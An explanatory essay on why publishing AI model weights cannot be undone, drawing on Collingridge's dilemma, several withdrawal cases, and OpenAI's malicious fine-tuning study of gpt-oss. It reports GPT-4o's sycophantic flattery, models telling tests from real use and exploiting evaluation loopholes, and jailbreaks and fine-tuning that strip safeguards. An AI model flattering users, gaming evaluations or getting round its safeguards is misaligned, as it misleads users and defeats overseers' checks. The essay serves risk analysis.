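# Publishing AI Model Weights as an Irreversible Step

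## Published weights and the problem of controlling a technology in time

The weights of an artificial intelligence (AI) model are the numbers that determine how the model turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Publishing them means making them available for public download. From then on, anyone who has a copy can run the model and change it. Some companies publish their models' weights, others keep them on machines they control, and several decide model by model.

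A developer that withholds a model's weights can still publish them later, but nobody can withdraw weights that are already public, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). Critics of openness are not the only ones who make this point. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that releases open models. The point reflects an older problem, how a society can get control of a technology before it is too late, which has had its own literature since about 1980.

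### What a downloader gets and what a host keeps

Weights are the numbers that a developer adjusts during training, running the model on a vast number of examples until its outputs serve the developer's purpose. For a large language model, the examples amount to trillions of tokens (small units of text), according to a 2024 report by the NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US commerce department. The size of the resulting file is the number of weights times the bytes each one takes up. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, which fill 810 gigabytes at their original precision of two bytes each, or 405 gigabytes at one byte each.

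In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculated the hardware needed to run such a file. The Nvidia processor in their example holds 80 gigabytes and cost about $25,000 at the time. The two-byte version of Llama needs eleven of these processors, or twelve for its longest inputs, at a cost of about $300,000 before servers and electricity. Small models distilled from DeepSeek's R1 (trained on its outputs) run on a personal computer. The claim that anyone can run a published model is therefore true of small models but exaggerated for the largest, although renting processors by the hour lets more people run those too.

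The holder of the file can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new material to change its behaviour. Fine-tuning takes far less skill and computing power than training from scratch, and people mostly do it for ordinary reasons, such as teaching a model a language that its original training covered poorly. It can also remove safeguards against harmful use, such as a trained tendency to refuse certain requests. Tse and colleagues note that even fine-tuning on harmless material can accidentally weaken them. Some alterations need no new data. The NTIA mentions quantisation, which stores the weights at lower precision, and merging several models into one.

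One person with the skill to remove a model's safeguards can share the altered model with many people who lack that skill. Distribution also does not depend on the developer's website. In 2023, Mistral AI released Mixtral 8x7B over BitTorrent, a protocol in which users' machines pass pieces of a file among themselves and no single party can stop the exchange.

With a hosted model, the provider keeps the weights, and users reach the model through a web page or an API, an interface through which other software sends requests. Every request passes through the provider's service, so the provider can update its filters, monitor patterns of use, revoke access or shut the service down (Zhang, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, 2026). Solaiman and colleagues add that the provider can limit the rate of requests and block individual users. A provider that finds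 a flaw can fix it for everyone at once. After the weights are published, a fixed version helps only those who choose to install it, and anyone who wants the flaw will keep the old version.

Hosted access has drawbacks for users. A provider that can monitor for misuse can also see confidential material, and it can change the model without notice, whereas a local copy stays the same until its owner changes it.

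Hosts do not always use their controls over a model, and those controls sometimes fail. Users "jailbreak" hosted models with prompts that get round the safeguards, and some providers let customers fine-tune through the API, which the NTIA describes as another way round them. In *Beyond Open vs. Closed*, a paper with eighteen signatories from AI companies, universities and civil society, Bateman, Baer and colleagues (2024) call monitoring by developers immature and uneven, and question how often the theoretical safety advantage of closed models appears in practice. A host that has never used its controls loses less by publishing the weights than one that has, but it still gives up the option of using them later.

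Intermediate arrangements exist, such as giving the weights only to vetted researchers. Zhang draws the critical line at the point where the public can download the weights, which makes the model open-weight. People often call such models "open source", but most offer less than the term implies. Open-source software must have a licence that permits nearly any use, modification and distribution. Many open-weight models have tighter licences, and most come without their training data and training code, so an outsider can alter the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch. Bateman and colleagues add that a skilled reader can fully analyse a program's behaviour from its source code, while nobody can yet do this from a model's weights.

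The missing parts hardly matter for control, because the weights alone are enough to run, fine-tune and redistribute a model, and licence restrictions can be hard to enforce.

### Two meanings of "loss of control"

In writing on AI safety, "loss of control" usually refers to an AI system escaping the control of the people meant to direct it, rather than to the publication of its weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by an international group of experts, uses the phrase for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts that definition for planning emergency responses. Other usage is looser. A policy practitioner quoted in *Signals in the Noise* (2026) finds the term "poorly defined to date", since even a chatbot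 that gets round a guardrail would technically qualify.

Publishing a model's weights ends the developer's control over who uses the model and for what. This is different from an AI system escaping human control, because each copy may do exactly what its holder tells it to, and any harm depends on who that holder is. For example, a gang that fine-tunes a published model to write malicious code still has full control of its copy.

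Loss of control over an AI system and the publication of its weights can overlap. If a downloaded copy began to act against its user's wishes, the developer could not switch it off remotely, and Bateman and colleagues count AI systems acting in unintended ways among the potential harms of publishing weights. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks that openness worsens because they found no substantial evidence that it does, and they say they will add it if evidence appears. Their finding doesn't settle the matter, since it covers only the evidence so far and the group includes a publisher of weights. Still, there are good reasons to treat the subjects separately, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) does, because the remedies differ. People need ways to supervise and correct an escaping system, whereas to deal with misuse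 of published weights they need to keep the capability from those who would misuse it or be able to withstand them. The control at issue in publication is human control over who can use a capability and how.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, society can still steer it, but people know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

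Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, identify three assumptions behind the dilemma: that a technology has an early and a late phase, that knowledge of its effects comes mainly in the late phase, and that the power to change its course lies mainly in the early phase. They also note that Collingridge is not very specific about what "early" and "late" mean.

Collingridge used the term "entrenchment" for the process by which a technology becomes hard to change over time. Other technologies adapt to the new one until they depend on it, which Liebert and Schmidt compare to a train on a track. Users build habits and social practices around it, which *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) counts as an obstacle to change alongside monetary cost. Firms with a stake in it resist change. Collingridge drew on nuclear power, air and water pollution, and the history of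 the motor car. One of his mechanisms comes from energy planning, where planners who fear a shortage build for a high forecast of demand. Consumers adjust to the ample supply, demand rises, and the forecast appears to have been right. He called this the hedging circle, and it makes the system hard to change without anyone deciding to do so.

Because foresight is poor, Collingridge advised choosing technologies whose mistakes can be found quickly and fixed cheaply, rather than concluding that control is hopeless. He called the expense of remedying a wrong decision its "control cost". He saw long lead times, large units, high capital requirements and dependence on special infrastructure as warning signs, and found them in nuclear power, system-built tower blocks, big irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle.

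Regulators have since done better than the dilemma alone suggests. The law-review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds a good deal of success. Governments dealt with car exhaust only after polluting cars had filled the roads, but control did catch up. The article counts such delayed control as a success only if nothing collapses suddenly or irreversibly in the meantime.

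### When control ends on one day

In Collingridge's cases, a technology gradually becomes harder to control as people invest in it and get used to it. Knowledge of its harm grows over the same period, so there are often years when people know something about the harm and can still feasibly act. Governments regulated car exhaust during such a period.

Publication removes that stretch for one form of control, withdrawal. Let $c(t)$ stand for the cost of withdrawing a model at time $t$, and $k(t)$ for what people know about its harms. Collingridge's difficulty is that both rise together. If a developer publishes at time $T$, $c(t)$ stays moderate up to $T$ and then jumps, perhaps to a level that no one can pay. Anything people learn after $T$ can still inform defences, laws and the next release. It comes too late for withdrawal. (Before $T$ the cost is not zero either. Customers build products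 on hosted models, and closing the service would hurt them, but that is entrenchment of the familiar, gradual sort.)

A sharp date has a clear advantage because the developer chooses $T$ and can postpone it, whereas no one chooses when Collingridge's "late" arrives. Until $T$, the developer can offer the model as a service, watch what happens and change course. Waiting forgoes whatever benefits publication would have brought, and it does not remove early ignorance. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, in which acting too early may entrench measures that do not work and waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. The NTIA adds that researchers mostly study the capabilities of models that are already out, so the evidence that would justify restricting a model may arise only after its release.

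Publishing weights also involves fewer decision-makers, since one company can do it alone, while a technology becomes entrenched through the choices of investors, suppliers, customers and governments over years. Bateman and colleagues observe that a fairly small number of for-profit firms have made most release decisions for highly capable models, largely in private. They add that these decisions are value judgements, because they depend on how much uncertainty the decision-maker will accept. A later government or a later management of the same firm may disagree with a decision to publish, but neither can reverse it.

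By Collingridge's criteria, published weights look like the flexible kind of technology he recommended, so his warning signs would not have applied to them. Training a large model takes heavy capital, but copying the finished file needs no special plant, and a small enough model runs on a single laptop. Published weights are permanent because they are easy to copy, whereas a power station is permanent because of the capital sunk in it. Nuclear power was his leading example of a technology beyond control, but *Social Control of Technological Risks* credits the good safety record of reactors partly to their small number and to the competent organisations that run them, which can build precaution into equipment and training. Hosted models are concentrated in a somewhat similar way, but publishing their weights removes that concentration.

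The break is less sharp than the jump in $c(t)$ implies. Large models tend to run in commercial data centres, which the NTIA considers relevant to whether legal means such as takedown requests can limit their spread. Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open-weight models to concentrate among well-resourced actors because of the hardware these models need. That offers some protection, but it will shrink if compression keeps reducing the computing power that a given ability requires.

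This raises two questions. The first is whether publishing weights is as final as both its critics and its defenders tend to say. The word "irreversible" covers both a copy that survives on a forgotten disk and a model that anyone can find, run and use to cause harm, and these are different situations. The second is whether developers have already taken this step for some capabilities. Collingridge wrote about technologies, but a developer controls only its own model. If the public already has an open-weight model with the same ability, keeping another on a server protects little. The NTIA therefore looks at marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people can already do with existing models and tools. Zhang reports that open-weight models are rapidly closing the gap with hosted ones and seem to match them in some domains, so $T$ may have passed for some abilities but not for others.

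## What can and cannot be undone after weights are published

Once a model's weights are available for download, there is "no way to implement a wholesale rollback of all existing copies", Bengio and colleagues write in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Some advocates of open release agree, including Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source publishing system Drupal. In *Responsibility follows control* (2026), he accepts that publication is "effectively irreversible", meaning that the developer can no longer withdraw every copy, monitor how people use the model, or keep its safeguards in place. Researchers also say that modified versions are hard to trace.

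Of these claims, the one about copies is almost literally true. The ones about fixes, monitoring and tracing are true of the developer but only partly true of everyone else.

### Two withdrawals that worked

In June 2026 the US company Anthropic withdrew two of its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, everywhere at once. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards and is for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer and goes only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Anthropic had released them on 9 June. Three days later the US Commerce Department told the company that it needed a licence to export them to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models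 for everyone.

The government acted on a report by Amazon researchers, who had found prompts that bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and led it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company responded by training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. On 26 June the government allowed access to Mythos 5 to resume for "certain trusted partners", according to the commerce secretary's letter, quoted by Fortune (2026). *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts their number at over 100 US companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day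 with the new classifier applied to all users.

Because nobody else had the weights, Anthropic could shut everyone out, readmit one group before another, and change what all users received. Even after the suspension, though, users kept whatever answers and code they had obtained in the first three days. Anthropic also reports that every model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, including Kimi K2.7, which belongs to a line of open-weight models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic had a commercial interest in that finding, but if it is right, part of the ability that worried the government was already available in other models, and no such order could withdraw it.

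Anthropic also thought the order was a mistake, and objected that a narrow bypass should not be grounds for recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people. A host can shut off a model because of a bad decision as easily as a good one. But a wrongful suspension can end, as this one did after less than three weeks, though customers lose access in the meantime.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company reversed a mistake within days. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it rolled out an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a provider gives a model before each conversation, which reduced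 the worst of the behaviour. On Monday it began to restore the previous version in full, which took around 24 hours.

OpenAI launched the update even though some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy in particular, and the small group of users who tried the new version before launch seemed to like it. The company recovered from the error because it could monitor the model in use and then replace it for everyone.

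OpenAI could withdraw an overly flattering version of GPT-4o, but it cannot take back copies of gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it published in August 2025. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares the two cases. People download gpt-oss-120b more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. If it had turned out to have the same fault, OpenAI could have posted a corrected file and asked people to switch. Some would probably have kept the flattering version, since test users had liked GPT-4o's.

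A host's ability to withdraw a model also depends on keeping the weights secure. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but they cite research indicating that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers. Thieves could keep the weights indefinitely, as downloaders can, and might get the model without any of the precautions a developer takes before a planned release.

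### Why nobody can delete every copy

A developer has no list of the people who hold its published weights, and it could not verify a deletion if it had one. A simple calculation shows how quickly the chance of complete deletion disappears. Suppose that each of $N$ holders, asked to delete the file, fails to do so with probability $q$, independently of the rest. The chance that no copy survives is then

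$$(1-q)^N.$$

If each holder independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of keeping the file, the chance of complete deletion is about 37% with 1,000 holders and less than one in 20,000 with 10,000 holders. These figures overstate the chance because people who want a model for harmful purposes are the least likely to delete it. One surviving copy is enough to start distribution again. A developer that uploads the wrong file can still fully undo the release by removing it before anyone downloads it, which may mean within minutes.

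Meta had a strong legal position when it tried to recover the weights of LLaMA, a language model announced in February 2023, because it had given them only to researchers who applied, on terms that forbade sharing them. Within about a week, someone had shared the weights over BitTorrent. Meta sent takedown requests to websites that hosted the files or tools for downloading them, and some of those pages disappeared, but users kept sharing copies directly between their own machines, where there was no website operator to receive a request.

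Withdrawing Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, achieved even less. Runway, which makes AI video tools, published the model in October 2022 and removed it from its official Hugging Face page in August 2024. Software that downloaded the file from that page stopped working until its maintainers changed the address. Other people had copies that the licence allowed them to share, and the model stayed available from other pages on Hugging Face.

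Bengio and colleagues think that removing a model from platforms such as Hugging Face and the code-sharing site GitHub still creates a significant barrier for many casual malicious users, though motivated ones can find a copy that someone has stored or posted elsewhere. The two cases suggest that this only works if the platform removes copies posted by other users as well as the developer's own page, since a casual user would otherwise find the model with one search.

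### Fixes that a holder can decline

People who hold published weights can ignore a fix, and how much this matters depends on whom the flaw hurts. When someone privately reports a security hole in Drupal, Buytaert writes, the project's security team keeps the report confidential while it prepares a fix, then publishes an advisory and tells site owners to upgrade. Nobody forces them to, but the hole exposes their own websites, so they have good reason to act. Some flaws in published models are similar. Companies that build products on an open-weight model inherit its weaknesses, such as vulnerability to inputs designed to mislead it, so they would want a repaired version, although some will be slow to install it, as with any software.

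The incentive is the opposite when the flaw lets a user harm other people. A fraudster has no reason to install a version that refuses to help with fraud. Even honest users may decline a safeguard that gets in their way. Anthropic says the classifier it added to Fable 5 flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic could accept these false alarms for all its users because none of them could switch the classifier off. If a developer releases such a separate filter alongside published weights, anyone who runs the model can disable it, which Casper and colleagues describe as trivial. Whether safeguards trained into the weights hold up better is a separate question.

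### What outsiders can still see

Casper and colleagues write that open-weight models "generally cannot be centrally monitored", but many people use these models through a company that runs them on its own machines and can watch for misuse much as Anthropic or OpenAI can. Buytaert points out that firms building products on a model also decide which data and tools the system can reach, which actions need a person's approval, and what gets logged.

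Once the weights are public, such oversight becomes optional for the user. A hospital can run its own copy to keep patient records from third parties, and a criminal can do the same to hide his requests. Buytaert argues that responsibility should follow these scattered points of control. This is a sensible way to assign duties among companies, but it offers little against a person who downloads the model and builds his own tool around it, because he alone sets its permissions.

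The 3 million monthly downloads of gpt-oss-120b show that the model has spread widely, but not who is using it or for what. They also do not show how many people use it, because one automated system can download the same file many times, and the count misses copies that users pass directly to each other.

Some modified versions of published models can be traced, because people openly share much of what they make. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and that researchers have identified variants built for malicious tasks. Such variants can be found when someone shares or sells them, but a version kept on a private machine leaves no public trace. Casper and colleagues list provenance and forensics, the methods for monitoring how models spread and what people use them for, among the areas with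 open technical problems.

Knowing a model's ancestry would not settle who is to blame for what it does. Several people in different countries may each have changed the model before it did any harm, and Bengio and colleagues consider it unclear who should be held responsible for a model modified for harmful purposes. A platform can remove a dangerous variant once it is identified, but this has the same limits as removing the original.

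### What stays adjustable

A developer fully controls its own download page, but Stable Diffusion 1.5 shows that this control achieves little by itself. Platforms can do more because they can ban models modified for harmful purposes in their terms of service and apply those terms to every account.

Companies that run open-weight models for paying customers can stop doing so whenever they choose. This matters most for models as large as Llama 3.1 405B, which few people can afford to run on their own hardware. The developer can ask these companies to stop, but it can insist only if the licence gives it grounds.

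Licences often give a developer no legal grounds to withdraw weights it has published. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that grants its rights irrevocably to anyone who keeps to its terms. Meta had better grounds to act against copies of LLaMA because its terms forbade redistribution. Either developer can set stricter terms for its next model. Licences mostly influence companies with assets and a reputation to protect, and have little effect on anonymous users who already intend to break the law.

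Later versions give a developer more influence over how many people keep using a published model, although they do not change the published file. If the developer publishes an improved model, most ordinary users will eventually switch to it for better results and current support. The developer can also keep the improved model on its own servers, so that the published one falls behind.

The hardware a model requires limits who can run it, but nobody controls that limit, and it tends to weaken over time. Quantisation lets the same model run on fewer processors, and newer processors do more for the same money. A small company may be able to afford to run a model a few years after its release, even if only a well-funded group could run it at first.

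A published model also loses relevance as better ones appear. After Meta published Llama 2 in July 2023 with a licence that allowed most commercial use, few people had much reason to look for the leaked LLaMA files. This did not restore control, because the leaked model became unimportant only when a stronger one was freely available. As newer models are published, recalling an older one becomes less useful and the public's access to its abilities grows.

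Old weights work as well as they ever did, but whether they remain dangerous depends on what else has changed. A model that finds software flaws becomes less useful to attackers as defenders repair the flaws it can find. An image generator used for abuse does not become obsolete in this way, because someone making abusive images does not need the newest model. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight diffusion models, the type of image generator that includes Stable Diffusion, have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

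### Collingridge's criteria applied to publication

Collingridge believed that people make early decisions about a technology in ignorance, meaning they cannot list all the possible outcomes, let alone assign odds to them. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, quotes his advice for that situation in three forms that Collingridge considered equivalent: make decisions that are easy to correct, choose systems that are easy to control, and keep future options open. Collingridge called a decision "corrigible", or easy to correct, if a mistake can be discovered quickly and fixed cheaply, and does little damage in the meantime.

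The GPT-4o update does fairly well by this standard. OpenAI recognised the error within two days of completing the rollout and took about two more to reverse it. The harm in the meantime was not negligible, since OpenAI acknowledged that such behaviour can raise concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance, but it stopped growing once OpenAI restored the old version.

Publishing weights may help a developer learn of some mistakes sooner, because outsiders can examine the model itself in ways that customers of a hosted model cannot. Bengio and colleagues think this makes it more likely, though not certain, that someone will find its flaws. Misuse is harder to notice, and may come to light later, because much of it happens on private machines. The developer can prepare a correction as fast as before, but there is no date by which every copy will have it. Publishing also reduces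 flexibility, because a developer can later reverse a decision to withhold weights but not a decision to publish them.

The harm a mistake could cause is a different kind of criterion, because it depends on what the model can do. If a model is too weak to be dangerous, being unable to correct a mistake may hardly matter, and Bengio and colleagues accept that the benefits of publishing such a model may outweigh the added risk. But an uncorrectable mistake could be disastrous if the model gave many people a serious new means of doing harm.

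Croy argues, against Collingridge, that being able to correct mistakes costs money and delays useful things, so it is worthwhile only if the mistakes are likely to be frequent or severe. Collingridge had ruled out such predictions and held that one could judge flexibility from the system alone. Croy also doubts that decision-makers can estimate the cost of correction in advance. Nobody in 1908 could have worked out what it would cost to monitor air pollution from cars, because nobody foresaw the problem.

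That second objection is weaker for published weights than for cars. A developer may not know which flaw will emerge, but it knows before release that it will be unable to withdraw the model. How bad the error might be remains uncertain, and Croy is right that the criteria cannot replace a forecast of that. Permanence makes a mistake worse, but it does not show that publication is a mistake.

Croy also objects to the advice to keep options open. He argues that every decision closes some options and opens others, so counting them is pointless and one has to ask which are worth having. Publication takes options away from the developer and gives new ones to everyone who downloads the model. Croy makes a more modest proposal than Collingridge's, that some of the alternatives under development should be corrigible, but not necessarily all. For AI this would mean a mixture of hosted and published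 models, which is roughly what exists now. Such a mixture is reassuring only if society could tolerate the worst mistake among the published models, because keeping one model on a server doesn't help retrieve another.

Collingridge's preference for many small units over a few large ones, which Genus and Stirling describe, favours publication in one respect, because each holder of the weights can repair, replace or keep a copy without asking anyone. OpenAI's rollback changed GPT-4o for all its users at once, whether or not they wanted the change. Publication is therefore better for a user whose model has a fault that hurts only him, but worse for anyone harmed by somebody else's copy, which the developer can no longer correct.

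### Which control goes and which stays

Once an outsider has downloaded the weights and intends to keep them, the developer can no longer withdraw the model from everyone, choose who may use it, impose a correction or observe all use. The developer cannot reverse this on its own.

Other kinds of control weaken gradually. A takedown makes copies hard to find until others repost them. Most individuals can't afford the hardware to run the largest models until compression and cheaper processors lower the cost. Hosting companies oversee fewer people as running the model at home becomes easier.

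The developer still fully controls its unreleased models and the terms on which it publishes the next one. Platforms still decide which files they list, hosting companies decide which models they run and for whom, and product builders decide what their systems may do. These decisions affect people who rely on somebody else's service, but not anyone who already has a copy of the weights and the means to run them.

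## What can be learned about a model before its weights are published

A test before release measures what the testers got out of a model with the methods, time and money they had. The weights stay the same after publication, but users' methods improve and computing gets cheaper. A developer deciding whether to publish therefore has to judge what other people could do with the weights in later years, which no test measures directly.

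### Why a test result goes out of date

Researchers use "elicitation" to mean getting a model to show its full ability. Let $a(t)$ be the best score anyone could get on a task at time $t$ from one fixed set of weights. New methods can raise $a(t)$, and it should not fall, because the old methods remain available. The score from a sound test on the publication date $T$ is at most $a(T)$, and lower if the testers overlook an existing method. If a new method appears a year later, a developer that hosts the model without publishing its weights can still retest it and act on the result, but one that has published the weights can do little except warn people.

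OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) shows how much a model's score can depend on how it is tested. Users of gpt-oss-120b can choose from three settings for how long it reasons before answering. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, it scored 50.4% at the lowest setting and 92.5% at the highest. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, it scored 5.2% at the lowest setting without tools and 19.0% at the highest setting with them. OpenAI built and tested all three settings, so these gains were no surprise, but the weights were the same throughout, and a tester who tried only the lowest setting would have badly underestimated the model.

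Fine-tuning by outsiders adds to the uncertainty. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that removing a model's safeguards exposes more additional dangerous ability in larger models than in smaller ones, so tests of the intact model become less reliable as models grow. They also warn that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations.

Cheaper hardware matters partly because it lets people try more often. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, estimated how gpt-oss-120b would do on professional-level hacking puzzles if it could keep trying. They modelled the percentage of puzzles solved at least once in $k$ attempts as

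$$100\left(1-(1-p)^{k^{\alpha}}\right),$$

where $p$ is the chance of success on one attempt and $\alpha$ adjusts for attempts that tend to fail in the same way. By this estimate, the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of them. OpenAI's main results allowed 12. Someone searching open-source code for flaws on his own machines could afford hundreds of attempts, and every fall in the price of computing makes them cheaper. On somebody else's live system, so many failures would probably give him away.

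### How large the later gains are

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) reviewed techniques such as better prompting and teaching a model to use tools. It gave an early general estimate of their benefit, expressing each gain as the extra training computation that would have produced the same improvement. Most of the techniques were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training computation, and some to more than a twentyfold increase, while fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. These figures are now mainly of historical interest. Developers do much more of this work themselves before release, so an outsider may have less left to add.

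The newer results for gpt-oss-120b are uneven. The released model scored zero on one set of long-form questions about biological threats because it refused to answer. After OpenAI's researchers trained it to comply and improved its biological abilities, it beat the experts' score of about 20%. In cybersecurity, the methods they tried beyond their main training added at most four percentage points. Having the model answer a biology question many times and taking the most common answer did not help.

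Wallace and colleagues had not expected dramatic gains in general ability, because OpenAI had already trained the model extensively. This suggests that a developer can reduce later surprises by getting as much as possible out of a model before release, although it cannot use methods that nobody has invented yet. No single multiplier applies to every field, because the same release can have a large hidden gain in one and almost none in another.

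### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

Developers of earlier open-weight models commonly estimated possible harm by checking how often the model refused unsafe requests, a test that covers only the released version. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues at the company trained versions of the larger gpt-oss model to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity. They called this "malicious fine-tuning" and kept the resulting weights private.

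"Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs" assumes an attacker with technical expertise, strong infrastructure, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. The paper leaves out AI self-improvement, the third danger that OpenAI tracks, because gpt-oss seemed far from the relevant threshold and fine-tuning was unlikely to change this much.

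The researchers compared their altered models with o3, a hosted OpenAI model. In biology, they also compared them with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, three open-weight models from Chinese companies, and used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, to approximate what someone could get by jailbreaking it.

| Test | Expert baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 | Against open-weight rivals |
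|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological know-how that is rarely written down | 80% | Below | One point ahead | Level with Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published lab protocols (ProtocolQA) | 54% | Below | Behind | Slightly ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long-form questions on biological threats | About 20% | Above | Behind | No clear difference |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols (TroubleshootingBench) | 36.4% | Below | Behind | Clearly ahead |
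| Professional hacking puzzles | None | Not measured | Behind | Not compared |
| Attacks on simulated networks | None | Not measured | Both 0% without hints | Not compared |

The 80% baseline is the score of the experts' most common answers, while the 36.4% baseline is the 80th-percentile score among 12 biologists with PhDs. The one-point lead over o3 means little, since o3 scores highest on that test as well in OpenAI's model card, which covers the release version. On the hacking puzzles, the fine-tuned version scored three points below o3, according to the model card. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On those, the fine-tuned model averaged about the same as o3 and three to five points more than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing.

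The first of two questions behind OpenAI's decision was whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to the "High" level in the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI used o3 as a reference point because it had already judged that model to be below High. The company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned models did not reach High in biology or the other field tested.

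The second question was whether publication would significantly advance the biological abilities of open-weight models, and the evidence on this changed during the work. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, which SecureBio found generally weaker than the fine-tuned gpt-oss. Then Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out, and OpenAI found in follow-up tests that they were competitive with the fine-tuned version. By the standard of marginal risk, gpt-oss had become safer to publish because other companies had published their own models. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could bring open-weight models to High without any one of them making a clear jump, so they advise developers to consider absolute risk as well.

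The researchers did not fine-tune the rival models or give them the same tools, which makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. Other limitations of the study make it look less dangerous. The training sets were fairly small and contained no previously unknown flaws in real software, and the researchers used simple tools and did not try restoring the hazardous texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for steps in an attack, and some had margins of error several points wide.

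The cybersecurity comparison is the most out of date. In August 2025, Wallace and colleagues placed every model they evaluated well below High in cybersecurity. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, has since found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, performs about as well on narrow cyber tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February 2026. Attackers now have less reason to use gpt-oss, but developers also cannot reuse its reassuring result for a new release.

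### What outside reviewers could check

METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, was one of three outside parties OpenAI asked to review its methods. METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI says it adopted nine. OpenAI had limited the review to suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days, and did not ask METR to judge whether publishing the weights was a good idea.

Some of the advice improved the tests. An earlier version of ProtocolQA had overstated models' performance, so OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected one. A wrong ProtocolQA score could have changed the conclusion, because it was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not already beaten the expert baseline. METR also pointed out a gap in the threat model. A biology start-up could retrain gpt-oss extensively for its own purposes and then publish the new weights, and OpenAI's study did not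 cover an attacker who started from those.

METR also asked which results would make a model count as High. OpenAI first answered that it decides through a holistic process that includes test results, threat models and available safeguards. It later said that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share them or the reasoning behind them. Outsiders therefore know that gpt-oss passed, but not how close it came to failing. METR did the review under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its report. METR says its conclusions did not change, although at OpenAI's request it removed a reference to an earlier draft of the study.

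*Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, RAND Corporation, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of the evaluation practices the paper proposes, and most met none.

### Ways to learn more before publishing

OpenAI tried publishing in stages with GPT-2, a text generator it announced in February 2019. It feared that people would use the model to produce deceptive text in bulk, so it first released only a small version. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model, with 1.5 billion weights, in November. Between releases, outside researchers studied how credible readers found the text and whether extremists could adapt the model. OpenAI reported in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then, researchers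 at Brown University had published their own full-size version. OpenAI could not take back any version once it had released it, and testing a small model can reveal only part of what a larger one will do.

A developer can first offer the full model as a hosted service and see what people ask for and which safeguards they get round. Casper and colleagues recommend such partial access because a developer can still change its safeguards and release plan if it discovers unexpected uses. But ordinary customers of a hosted service cannot alter the weights freely, so a trial without serious misuse is weak evidence of what fine-tuning could do. Someone planning serious harm also has a reason to wait for a copy that nobody monitors. A developer would therefore also need a worst-case study like OpenAI's.

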